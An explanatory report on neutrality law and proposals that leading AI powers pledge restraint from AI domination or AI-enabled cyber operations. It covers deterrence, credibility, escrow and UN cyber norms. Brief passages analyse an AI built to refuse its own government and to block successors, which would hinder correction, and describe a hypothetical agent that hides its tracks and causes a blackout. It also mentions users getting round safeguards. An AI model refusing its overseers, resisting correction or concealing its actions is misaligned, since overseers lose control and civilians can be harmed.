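# Neutrality as a proposed rule for AI and cyber competition between great powers

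## What neutrality means and what these proposals ask

Neutrality is the legal status of a state that takes no part in a war between other states. It carries rights, chiefly to be left out of the fighting, and duties, chiefly not to help either side. Under some recent proposals, a leading AI power such as the United States or China would promise not to use AI to dominate other countries, or would give up some or all AI-enabled cyber operations. "Algorithmic neutrality" and "cyber neutrality" are convenient names for such promises, though neither is an established term. The comparison with legal neutrality is imperfect in one respect, because the state making the promise is itself one of the competitors.

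### The law of neutrality

States practised neutrality for centuries before they wrote its rules down. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) dates the practice to the fourteenth century at the latest. Trade did much to shape it, because empires wanted their merchant fleets safe during other states' wars and smaller nations wanted to sell to both sides. The main written rules come from the Second Hague Peace Conference of 1907, which produced Convention V on neutrality in land war and Convention XIII on neutrality in naval war.

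The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) begins by declaring neutral territory inviolable. A belligerent, meaning a state that is party to the armed conflict, may not move troops or munitions convoys across it, build a wireless station there to communicate with its forces, or recruit fighters there. If a belligerent tries, the neutral state may resist by force without committing a hostile act. The sea rules, which the US Department of the Navy's *Law of Naval Warfare* (1955) reprints in full, are looser. Belligerent warships may pass through neutral waters, and they may stay in a neutral port for up to twenty-four hours unless local law provides otherwise.

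In return, the neutral state has duties of abstention, impartiality and prevention. Abstention means staying out of the hostilities and, for the state itself, supplying neither side with warships or war material. Impartiality means that any restriction it places on one belligerent must also apply to the other. The restriction may affect them unequally, so a neutral that bans all arms exports is still impartial even if only one side was buying.

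The duty of prevention requires a neutral state to stop belligerents from doing the forbidden things on its territory. The wording for land war is absolute, but at sea Convention XIII requires only the surveillance that the neutral's means allow. Cordey and Kohler read the duty in general as one of best efforts. NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE, notes that it is unsettled how far the duty extends to computer networks. If a neutral cannot or will not stop one side from using its territory, it may have to tolerate the other side acting against that side's forces there.

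A neutral state may not arm a belligerent, but Convention V does not oblige it to stop private companies from doing so, or from letting belligerents use their telegraph and telephone cables. It may restrict such dealings, provided it restricts them for both sides. According to Cordey and Kohler, even the Swiss delegates at The Hague were surprised that private arms sales did not count as a breach. This distinction between a government and its companies would be awkward to carry over to AI, since private companies build most of the leading systems.

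The law also applies only during an international armed conflict, meaning one between states, and governments disagree about how serious a conflict must be to trigger a neutral's duties. France has traditionally looked for a declaration of war, while the United States looks for hostilities of some length and intensity. Cordey and Kohler point out that most confrontations in cyberspace never reach that level. Even in a war, binding measures by the UN Security Council can override a neutral's impartiality. The law is old, but the International Court of Justice reaffirmed in 1996 that neutrality is part of customary international law, the body of rules that binds states through accepted practice.

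### Kinds of neutrality, and some neighbours

Wartime neutrality covers one conflict and ends early if the state joins the war or an invader forces it to fight. Permanent neutrality covers all future wars, so it also creates duties in peacetime. A permanently neutral state such as Switzerland must stay out of military alliances, because an alliance could oblige it to fight. Armed neutrality is a policy of defending neutral status by force, and a state can combine it with either wartime or permanent neutrality. ICT4Peace's *Swiss Neutrality in the Age of Cyber Warfare*, which follows the Swiss foreign ministry's account, goes further and lists self-defence among a neutral state's obligations.

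Neutralisation is an agreement among powers to keep a territory or domain out of their military rivalry. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) quotes a 1910 definition by Cyrus French Wicker, which says the purpose is to remove objects of dispute by placing them permanently outside war. *Neutralised states* (1952) quotes the international lawyer Starke, for whom ordinary neutrality is a voluntary policy that a state can end whenever it likes. Neutralisation is a permanent legal status that the state cannot abandon without the agreement of the interested powers.

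The Åland Islands, an autonomous part of Finland, are both demilitarised and neutralised, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *The special status of the Åland Islands*. Demilitarisation means that nobody may station forces or build fortifications there, and neutralisation means that states must keep the islands outside the threat of war. nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland's Demilitarization and Neutralization* calls such a place "neutralized" rather than "neutral" because an international obligation protects it, not a local policy of staying out of wars.

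Political non-alignment is much looser. A non-aligned state declines to join a military bloc, but that choice gives it no special legal status. E-International Relations notes that people often group military non-alignment with neutrality, although technically it is not neutrality.

### From bystanders to competitors

Under the Hague rules, a neutral state must stay out of the war, and the belligerents must leave it alone. The law of neutrality does not limit what belligerents do to each other, though other parts of the law of war do. The AI proposals instead ask the competitors themselves to hold back, mostly in peacetime, when the Hague duties do not apply.

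*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the fullest version, though it uses the term "restraint" and not "neutrality". Under restraint, the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it acquired AI that made this easy. Patell and Guest distinguish restraint from deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities between countries, and from refraining from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at all.

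Restraint shares features with both neutralisation and arms control. Like neutralisation, it aims to take something out of the rivalry between powers, although AI is not a small state with borders on a map. It also binds the competitors' own conduct, as arms control does, but arms control usually limits what a state may possess, while restraint limits only what it may do with what it has. In the terms used for Åland, a ban on building powerful AI would resemble demilitarisation, while restraint resembles neutralisation of a place that is still full of weapons.

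The proposals also differ from real neutralisation. One measure that Patell and Guest discuss is a public vow by the US government. A government can take back a vow on its own, just as it can end ordinary neutrality, and Starke's point about needing the other powers' consent would apply only if the vow became a treaty. The abstaining power would also lack the inviolable territory that the law grants a neutral. It would hope instead for a practical benefit, a lower risk that a frightened rival launches a preventive attack to stop the abstaining power from becoming too strong later.

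A cyber version of the same idea has already come up in the UN's negotiations on state behaviour in cyberspace. A proposal there to reserve cyberspace for "peaceful use" borrowed from nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose states agree to keep such weapons out. *UN Norms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the concept absurd, "especially coming from Russia and China", and judges that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. That objection to total abstention still leaves room for narrower promises, which most of the serious argument is about.

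### Cyber operations and the trouble with the labels

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt, damage or take control of another party's systems. Espionage copies information and leaves the system running, and states treat it differently. In practice, the two occur together. Pytlak's *Governance of cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology* describes rival states disrupting critical infrastructure, spying and stealing data in peacetime. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025) estimates that 40 or more states could mount cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011.

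The 2008 cyberattacks on Georgia are an example of a simple operation, and they prompted what seems to be the first sustained discussion of "cyber neutrality". *Georgia's Cyber Left Hook* (Korns and Kastenberg, 2009) recounts the events. On 19 July attackers overwhelmed the Georgian president's website with a distributed denial of service attack, in which many computers at once send a site more traffic than it can handle. A larger wave began on 8 August, as Russian troops moved into South Ossetia, and within two days most Georgian government websites were down. Georgia then moved the websites of its president and defence ministry to a private hosting company in Atlanta without first asking the US government, and the attackers went on to attack the American servers.

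The two officers asked whether all this had endangered US neutrality. They define cyber neutrality as a state's right to maintain relations with every party to a cyber conflict. To keep this right, the state must not launch attacks itself and must act against attacks that pass through its networks. Cordey and Kohler use the term in much the same way. So the established use of "cyber neutrality", to the extent there is one, concerns third states, and a competitor's promise to refrain from cyber operations is close to the opposite case.

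"Algorithmic neutrality" is a worse label for these proposals, since it usually means freedom from bias or, in the stricter definition in *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), that no values outside an algorithm's purpose affect its results. No treaty or official text appears to pair the two labels, and no influential author appears to have coined "algorithmic neutrality" for a pledge between states. The labels are best read as loose descriptions of a family of proposals. They can refer to at least four different promises, so it helps to ask which one a speaker has in mind when they come up in a policy argument.

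### Four undertakings

Suppose Northland leads the world in AI and Southland is its main rival. Midland, a small country allied with neither, hosts a large data centre. A private company runs the centre and rents computing power to Midland's hospitals, a ministry in Southland and businesses from Northland.

**Not using AI to dominate others.** This promise is about an outcome. It would forbid Northland to use its AI to bring down Southland's government, or to disable Southland's nuclear forces and then dictate terms. It responds to the fear that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains why some people expect this. They think advanced AI would yield new weapons of mass destruction and perhaps cyberattacks able to knock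 out a rival's capacity to retaliate. Patell and Guest are not convinced that such an advantage is possible, but think that rivals may act on the fear of it anyway. They call the worst use of such an advantage "trampling", meaning ending another country's existence as a state.

The promise's scope depends on its wording. Restraint, as they define it, rules out only threats to a rival's survival. The public vow they give as an example is wider, since it would limit powerful AI to uses that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty. If Northland used its lead to force a lopsided trade deal on Southland, it would keep the narrow promise but arguably break the wide one. Northland could go on building the most powerful AI it can under either wording.

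**Not conducting certain AI-enabled cyber operations.** This promise restricts the means a state may use. It would forbid Northland to send AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) into the controls of Southland's power grid, whether or not Northland had any hope of dominating anyone. Its effect depends mostly on which operations it covers. A ban covering only power grids and hospitals would still allow attacks on Southland's arms factories, and one covering only disruption would let Northland's agents read every file in Southland's ministries. If the ban is limited to operations that use AI, it must also specify how much use of AI counts, since a human team might use a model only to write part of its code.

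**Not using or harming third states' infrastructure.** Midland is the state that gains from this undertaking. Northland could not rent servers in Midland's data centre to attack Southland, and could not shut the centre down because a Southland ministry uses it. Cordey and Kohler distinguish operations against a neutral state, from it and through it. The last is the hard case, because internet traffic crosses borders without anyone choosing the route. This undertaking is the closest to existing law. Belligerents in a war must already respect neutrals' territory, and the proposal would extend a similar duty to peacetime.

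The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy made a related proposal to protect the internet's "public core" from unwarranted state interference. The core could include undersea cables and the servers that translate web names into addresses. This proposal comes closest of the related ones to neutralisation in Wicker's sense, since it places particular things off limits.

**Not forcing third states to choose a side.** Northland could not threaten to cut off Midland's access to advanced chips unless Midland evicted its Southland customers. Cordey and Kohler reported in 2021 that China and the United States were already pressing smaller states in this way, over public statements and over whose technology they bought. Neither Hague Convention has an article on diplomatic or commercial pressure. The closest clause, in Convention XIII, forbids a belligerent to treat a neutral's exercise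 of its rights as an unfriendly act, but it covers only the rights in that convention. This promise is the vaguest of the four, because great powers offer and withhold favours all the time, and somebody would have to decide when an offer becomes a threat.

Northland could keep any one of these promises while breaking another. It could give up cyber operations and still dominate Southland with missile defences that its AI designed. It could respect Southland's survival and still cut off power to a Southland city every winter. It could settle everything with Southland and then coerce Midland with Southland's consent. An argument for one promise therefore does not carry over to the others. For instance, the fear of a preventive attack gives Northland a reason to reassure Southland that it will not be dominated, but hardly any reason to leave Midland alone.

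## The case for a pledge not to use AI to dominate other states

The main argument for this pledge is that it serves the interests of the state that makes it. If Southland fears that Northland will use AI to dominate it, Southland may attack while it still can, and Northland would then face a war over something it might never have intended to do. Patell and Guest apply this argument to the United States. They claim that restraint is a plausible enough way to avoid such a war that it should be weighed against the alternatives, but not that it is the best way.

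The attack could take many forms. In a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations as well as missile strikes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models or the people who build them. Mueller draws a parallel with Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly if they expected to lose the AI race decisively.

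Private companies build most of the leading AI, but Patell and Guest argue that it still makes sense to ask a government for this promise, because governments can buy what companies build and may become more closely involved with them in future. Rivals may also assume that a company and its government are closer than they are. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

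### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could let one state dominate others, comparing a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The strongest reply comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who writes in Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

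A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender can make the strike harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and choosing between plans at random. A cyberattack might disable those command systems, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government.

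Fearon considers perfect defence even less likely. If AI made missiles useless, a frightened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He allows one exception, AI that lets one side control the minds of selected people, but he doubts this will happen.

If Fearon is right, economic growth would not give the leader a decisive advantage either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. They have also let it resist American pressure to stop developing them. Fearon expects AGI to improve ordinary weapons, and thinks a one-sided lead in cyber operations could help greatly on the battlefield, at least in the short run. But he does not think these advantages would let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed state.

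Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) and a forthcoming paper by Coates to support the point that a decisive advantage requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. The leader would have to be confident of keeping the damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough for such an advantage.

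Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects on different grounds. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. One country would therefore not gain the power to impose its will on the rest at any single moment. This argument seems weaker than Fearon's. Small steps can still add up to a large lead, especially if better AI speeds up AI research, and Patell and Guest mention this compounding as one way the United States could pull far ahead.

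Fearon's argument depends less on the pace of AI progress, because submarines remain hard to find and a first strike remains impossible to rehearse. But it applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Midland has none, so AI could make it much easier for Northland to overrun Midland, which is too weak to threaten a serious preventive attack.

### Would a frightened rival attack?

Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, a rival might attack because it believes otherwise. Mueller stresses that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Patell and Guest note that writers disagree widely about the likelihood of preventive war, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak are at the low end, and the title of their 2025 article on how AI could cause the next big war ends with "and why it probably won't".

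In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives several reasons for doubt. China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American laboratories, and attacking them would be counterproductive. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. Deterrence also usually works between great powers, because the harm a major war would do is so obvious.

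Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would not often be reliable enough to justify starting a war. When he wrote in February 2026, neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. According to most reports he had seen, Chinese experts viewed the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage.

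These are good reasons to think a full-scale preventive war is unlikely, but they apply less to sabotage. Mueller warns that smaller attacks are harder to deter because they seem to take fewer resources and to be easier to hide, and that a small conflict can grow into a large one. The case for reassurance therefore depends on a small chance of an enormous loss and a larger chance of attacks that might escalate. Another danger, which Patell and Guest mention, is that a frightened government might develop its own AI recklessly to keep up.

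### Why the promise is hard to believe

A state's commitment is credible if the other side believes the state will keep it. Patell and Guest describe two ways to achieve this, both of which powerful AI makes harder. Northland could show that it does not want to destroy Southland, or it could ensure that it would not benefit from doing so or would be unable to.

The first difficulty is called the **power shift problem**. Southland needs to know how Northland will behave after it has acquired overwhelming power. Northland's behaviour today is poor evidence of that, because it still needs trading partners and fears retaliation. It may later need nobody, and a fine that seems huge now might be trivial to an economy that AI has made many times larger.

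There is also a **type shift problem**. In the standard theory, a state has a fixed "type", meaning here how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. But governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds. Southland might trust Northland's current president completely and still worry about the next one, or about how absolute power would change the current one. No official has ever held that much power, so Southland has no track record to consult.

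Mueller is also cautious about reassurance. He points out that reputations change slowly, and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something to confirm their suspicions. When a government's actions conflict with its words, these audiences will judge it by its actions. A country that races to build the most powerful AI while promising never to misuse it should expect some doubt about that promise.

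### Making the promise costly

A state can easily make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, so scholars of international relations look for costly signals. Patell and Guest distinguish four types by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later behavior. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

**Tying hands** means creating a penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its word. The standard example is a public vow. Suppose breaking the vow would do Northland 20 units of harm, through anger at home and lost trust abroad. Northland would keep the vow if it stood to gain 10 units from dominating Southland, but break it if it stood to gain 100. Because of the power shift, the same government could stand to gain 10 today and 100 once its AI is good enough.

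In the formal model in the paper's appendix, aggressive and peaceful governments both make the pledge and keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Southland therefore can't infer Northland's character from the pledge, but it can relax anyway because Northland would not benefit from breaking it.

The pledge could show whether a government is aggressive only under more unusual conditions. An aggressive government would have to prefer an early war to holding overwhelming power without using it, perhaps because it feared that Southland would catch up. The penalty for breaking the pledge would also have to exceed the gain from domination by at least the loss from a war. If Northland would gain 100 from domination and lose 20 in a war, the penalty would have to be at least 120.

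Breaking a vow probably could not bring a penalty near that size. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish promise-breakers by treating them worse in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might not care. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be prosperous and admired than rule the world as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

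**Sunk costs** are costs that the state pays at once, whatever it does afterwards. They are poor evidence of sincerity here, because an aggressive state has even more reason to pay them. Suppose again that a war would cost Northland 20. A peaceful Northland would pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive Northland that expects to gain 100 from domination would pay up to 120, because it avoids the war and gets to dominate Southland later. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a peaceful one would, so Southland learns nothing from seeing it. The payment also doesn't change what Northland will want to do later, because the money is gone either way.

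**Installment costs**, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, come due later whatever the state does. They fail for the same reason as sunk costs, although the wasted money might make voters angrier if the government later broke its word.

**Reducible costs** are more promising. The state pays up front and recovers some or all of the money if it behaves as promised. For example, Northland might deposit 90 with a third party and lose it if it attacked Southland. Reputational damage of 20 would bring the total penalty to 110, so even a government that would gain 100 from domination would do better to keep its promise. This approach doesn't rely on angry voters or on other countries keeping their leverage, but the deposit must be large enough and the third party must be able to keep it.

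### How much reassurance a rival needs

Reassurance looks almost hopeless in the hardest version of the problem, where Southland is certain that Northland will gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would have doubts. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that Northland will be the one to get it, or that Northland would use it to destroy Southland. Patell and Guest argue that a fairly modest promise could be enough to reassure a rival with such doubts.

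Suppose Southland thinks there is a 0.3 chance that domination is possible. If it is possible, there is a 0.5 chance that Northland gains the ability, and then a 0.4 chance that Northland uses it. Multiplying these gives a 0.06 chance that Northland dominates Southland. If Southland would lose 100 by being dominated, its expected loss from waiting is 6. It would lose 20 in a preventive war, so it does not attack.

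In this case Southland would stay calm without any further promise, but reassurance matters when its fears have grown. The table compares three sets of beliefs and shows the effect of a promise that lowers the last probability by 0.2.

| Southland's beliefs (illustrative) | Domination is possible | Northland gets there | Northland would use it | Expected loss | Attack, if war costs 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
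| Doubtful | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | No |
| Alarmed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25.2 | Yes |
| Alarmed, after a promise | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 16.8 | No |
| Certain of Northland's advantage | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 90 | Yes |
| Certain, after a promise | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 70 | Yes |

The same promise prevents a war in the alarmed case but achieves nothing when Southland is certain of Northland's advantage. To prevent war then, Northland would have to bring the chance of misuse down to 0.2, which is the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. Patell and Guest derive this threshold when they analyse type shifts. Even if Southland trusted today's government completely, it would still gain by attacking if the chance of that government turning aggressive later were above 0.2.

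The promise may not have to last forever, either. If Southland expects to catch up in ten years, it only needs to trust Northland to keep the promise for those ten years.

A promise is only one way to prevent the attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. This restraint would lower the first probability in the table. He admits that a government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to attract investment with dramatic predictions. Accepting Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons might calm Chinese leaders more than any American promise would.

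The table also assumes that a preventive attack would work. If it had only a 50% chance of stopping Northland, attacking would remove only half of the expected loss. In the alarmed case, it would spare Southland a loss of 12.6 but bring a loss of 20, so Southland would wait even without a promise. Several RAND researchers focus mainly on reducing the incentive to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first.

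Mazarr's strategy relies mainly on resilience, from dispersed and hardened data centres to much better cybersecurity. He also suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States show restraint in using new AI-enabled capabilities so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but treats them as a basis for further confidence-building measures.

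Resilience and reassurance can conflict. Mueller notes that a country might reassure a rival by leaving its AI industry open to attack, but it cannot then also protect the industry as well as possible. Most measures do not conflict so directly. Hardening a data centre, for instance, gives a country little extra ability to attack anyone.

*AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 paper by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. It does not propose a pledge about the use of AI. The paper supports the case for one only indirectly, because Lonergan and Jensen think China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States. A government that agreed would have less reason to seek domination itself.

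### Taking the option away

A state could try to make itself unable to dominate others. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A guarantee about capabilities would mean building AI that cannot design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. A guarantee about propensities would mean building AI that always refuses to do these things, even when its own government orders it to. If Southland fully believed such a guarantee from Northland, it would have no reason to fear Northland's intentions.

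The technical obstacles are severe. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users have often found ways around the systems' safeguards. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Proposed controls built into AI chips might help but could take years to develop. Southland would also need proof that Northland had no secret system without the guarantee.

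Even an AI that refuses to help with an attack could invent something that makes one possible. It might discover a new material or a new kind of sensor, which a military could then use without the AI's help. Blocking all such research would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee that applies to one model achieves little if that model can help to train another without it. Each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the guarantee. This looks both difficult and dangerous. Researchers generally want to be able to correct an AI's goals if something goes wrong, and this scheme would, by design, make that harder. Someone could also use the same method to lock in much worse principles than respect for other countries.

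### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest also propose more ordinary measures, to be used together because none is likely to be enough alone. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Developers could write specifications that require American AI systems to act in line with these promises, and train the systems to follow them.

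This might still be useful as a signal, though as a guarantee it would have all the problems just described. The government could require audits whenever someone removes the rule from a model, limit access to models without it, and publish any change to the specification. An aggressive president could get around all of this, but it would take some effort, and other people would be more likely to notice.

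The government could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty and change the rules for Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's security arrangements for its most sensitive technology. At present the Secretary of Defense can keep certain information about a programme from all but a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for weapons that AI helped create, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

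They would also give Congress more say over the use of force. Presidents have often ordered limited strikes without its approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A requirement to consult Congress first would give opponents a chance to object and make breaking the pledge politically harder at home. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. A new requirement would need more careful wording, because a first strike by autonomous weapons could end within hours and involve no soldiers, which would put it outside that definition.

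Covert action is another gap. The president must normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires only a report "in a timely fashion", and the White House and Congress have disagreed about what that means. A pledge that Congress could enforce against open war but not against a secret operation would do little to reassure Southland.

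Diplomacy would support all of this. A state can give private assurances it doesn't mean, so a rival has little reason to believe them. But regular meetings can help with the type shift problem, because each new government can repeat the promise and show that its aims have not changed. Meetings also let the leader find out whether its rival believes the promise. Without them, an attack might be the first clear sign that the promise had failed to reassure the rival.

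Some of these signals could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote new rules for AI-derived superweapons, Southland might conclude that such weapons were close. In the table's terms, Southland would think Northland less likely to misuse an advantage but more likely to gain one soon. Patell and Guest see this risk in changing both the secrecy rules and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but they expect the benefits of changing the secrecy rules to outweigh it. That is plausible if the rival already expects such weapons, but less so if the announcement is its first sign of them.

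### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

If the ordinary measures failed and war seemed close, a government might consider more drastic ones. Patell and Guest discuss three. They say the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

The first is **escrow**, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. But if Northland gets its deposit back after ten years, it can wait until then and attack. Northland might solve this by depositing something it can use without ever taking it back. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in Midland and use them remotely, knowing that Midland could seize or destroy them if Northland attacked Southland. A temporary deposit might also be enough if it gave the two sides time to negotiate or let Southland catch up.

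Another problem is that AI might make Northland so rich that it could easily afford to lose anything it had been willing to deposit earlier. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A Northland strong enough to crush Southland might also take its deposit back by force. Midland could try to destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so Northland would have to strike both countries at once. That is harder than striking one, but it makes Midland a target, and Midland may object to that.

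**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The idea comes from Eric Drexler, who described it in 1987. Active shields would have to make up a large part of Northland's arsenal, since otherwise it could attack with its other weapons. Southland would also need to know that nobody had removed the locks that keep the shields from firing first, or built replacements without those locks.

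The locks would have to be very hard to fool. Northland might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while Southland might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also have an incentive to propose rules it secretly knew how to cheat. A simpler rule might work better, such as requiring missiles to switch themselves off when they enter Southland's airspace. A missile would then only have to detect its own location, which is much easier than working out who started a war.

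**Automatic degradation** would disable some of Northland's own assets if it struck first, for example by cutting the power to its main military data centres. Patell and Guest find a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A penalty that nobody can stop is more convincing but also more dangerous if the evidence is false. Southland might fake a Northland attack to shut down Northland's defences. Northland could also build new AI systems outside the scheme, but that would take time and money.

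The more convincing these measures become, the more control the state gives up. A great power would probably accept the strongest of them only if it were already very afraid of war.

### Is restraint a concession?

Patell and Guest argue that the pledge is for the leading country's own benefit, in answer to critics who may object that it should not make promises to its adversaries at all. A war with a near-equal rival would do severe harm even to the winner, and the leader only has to decide that keeping the option of destroying its rivals is not worth that risk. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable, when it could have designed them to win a nuclear war.

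This answer is convincing for the basic pledge, because a country that has no wish to destroy its rivals loses little by saying so and can still compete in every other way. It is less convincing for the drastic measures. Putting half of a country's AI chips under foreign control would be a real sacrifice and could leave the country worse off if its rival had never planned to attack.

Patell and Guest also acknowledge that once the United States could make believable promises of this kind, adversaries might try to coerce it into making others. Southland might first ask Northland to respect its existence, then ask for a veto over Northland's alliances. Patell and Guest leave open how to design a commitment that works for the reasonable demand but not for the others.

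## The case for banning some AI cyber operations

Supporters of a ban on some AI-enabled cyber operations want to rule out those that could kill civilians or start a war by mistake, whatever the attacker's aims.

One advantage of such a ban over a pledge not to dominate anyone is that it can be tested sooner. Nobody can test that pledge until Northland has the power to break it, whereas a state could break a cyber ban any day. A state that keeps the ban can therefore build up a record of doing so, at least if others can tell who is behind an attack.

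The proposals range from a ban on all hostile use of networks to a rule that a person must approve certain attacks, which is arguably not a ban. Governments have been more willing to accept the narrower proposals.

### Cyberspace for peaceful purposes only

Russia and China have pressed for the broadest ban at the UN, where they want states to use cyberspace only for peaceful purposes. In 2011, together with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they proposed a code of conduct whose signatories would promise not to use networks for hostile activities or acts of aggression. They sent the UN a revised version in 2015.

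Read literally, "exclusively peaceful" would forbid nearly everything a military cyber command does, with or without AI. But the phrase can also be read to forbid much less. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses it for the Moon, and also expressly bans military bases and weapons tests there. In space more generally, the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive", which allows spy satellites. On that reading, Northland could keep copying Southland's files and could attack Southland's networks in self-defence.

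Under the code, states would also cooperate against information that incites terrorism, separatism or extremism. Democracies tend to distrust this part because a government can define those terms broadly enough to include its critics.

The United States and its allies also want states to affirm that the law of war limits cyber operations during armed conflicts, for instance by protecting hospitals. Russia and China have resisted saying so explicitly, partly arguing that it would treat cyberspace as a legitimate battlefield. Their concern has some merit, but if the ban failed, civilians would be worse off without agreed rules for cyberwar. The ban would probably fail if RUSI is right that no major power will renounce offensive operations.

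### Critical infrastructure and the UN norms

A narrower rule would protect the services that civilians depend on, such as electricity, water and hospitals. States have already accepted a voluntary version of it. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. The General Assembly then called on all UN members to use the group's report as a guide.

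Two of the eleven norms restrict attacks directly. States should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, through cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law. They also should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, which handle cyber incidents, or use their own teams for attacks. Another norm is that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, which resembles a neutral state's duty of prevention.

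The other eight mostly concern cooperation and good practice. States should work together on security, weigh all the relevant information before they blame anyone for an incident, and help each other against criminals and terrorists. They should respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, and answer reasonable requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack. They should also secure supply chains and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

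The infrastructure norm does not change the wartime rule that an army may attack a power station supplying enemy forces if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. It also does not clearly forbid Northland from hiding code in Southland's grid for later use, as long as the power supply is not interrupted.

The word "intentionally" is also awkward to apply to AI agents. Suppose Northland sends an agent to copy files from a Southland electricity company, and the agent causes a blackout by shutting down a control system while covering its tracks. Northland could truthfully say that it never intended the blackout.

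None of the eleven norms is specific to AI, which seems to be an advantage. An attack on a hospital is just as bad if people wrote all the code, and a rule that applies regardless of method avoids a long argument about how much use of AI to allow.

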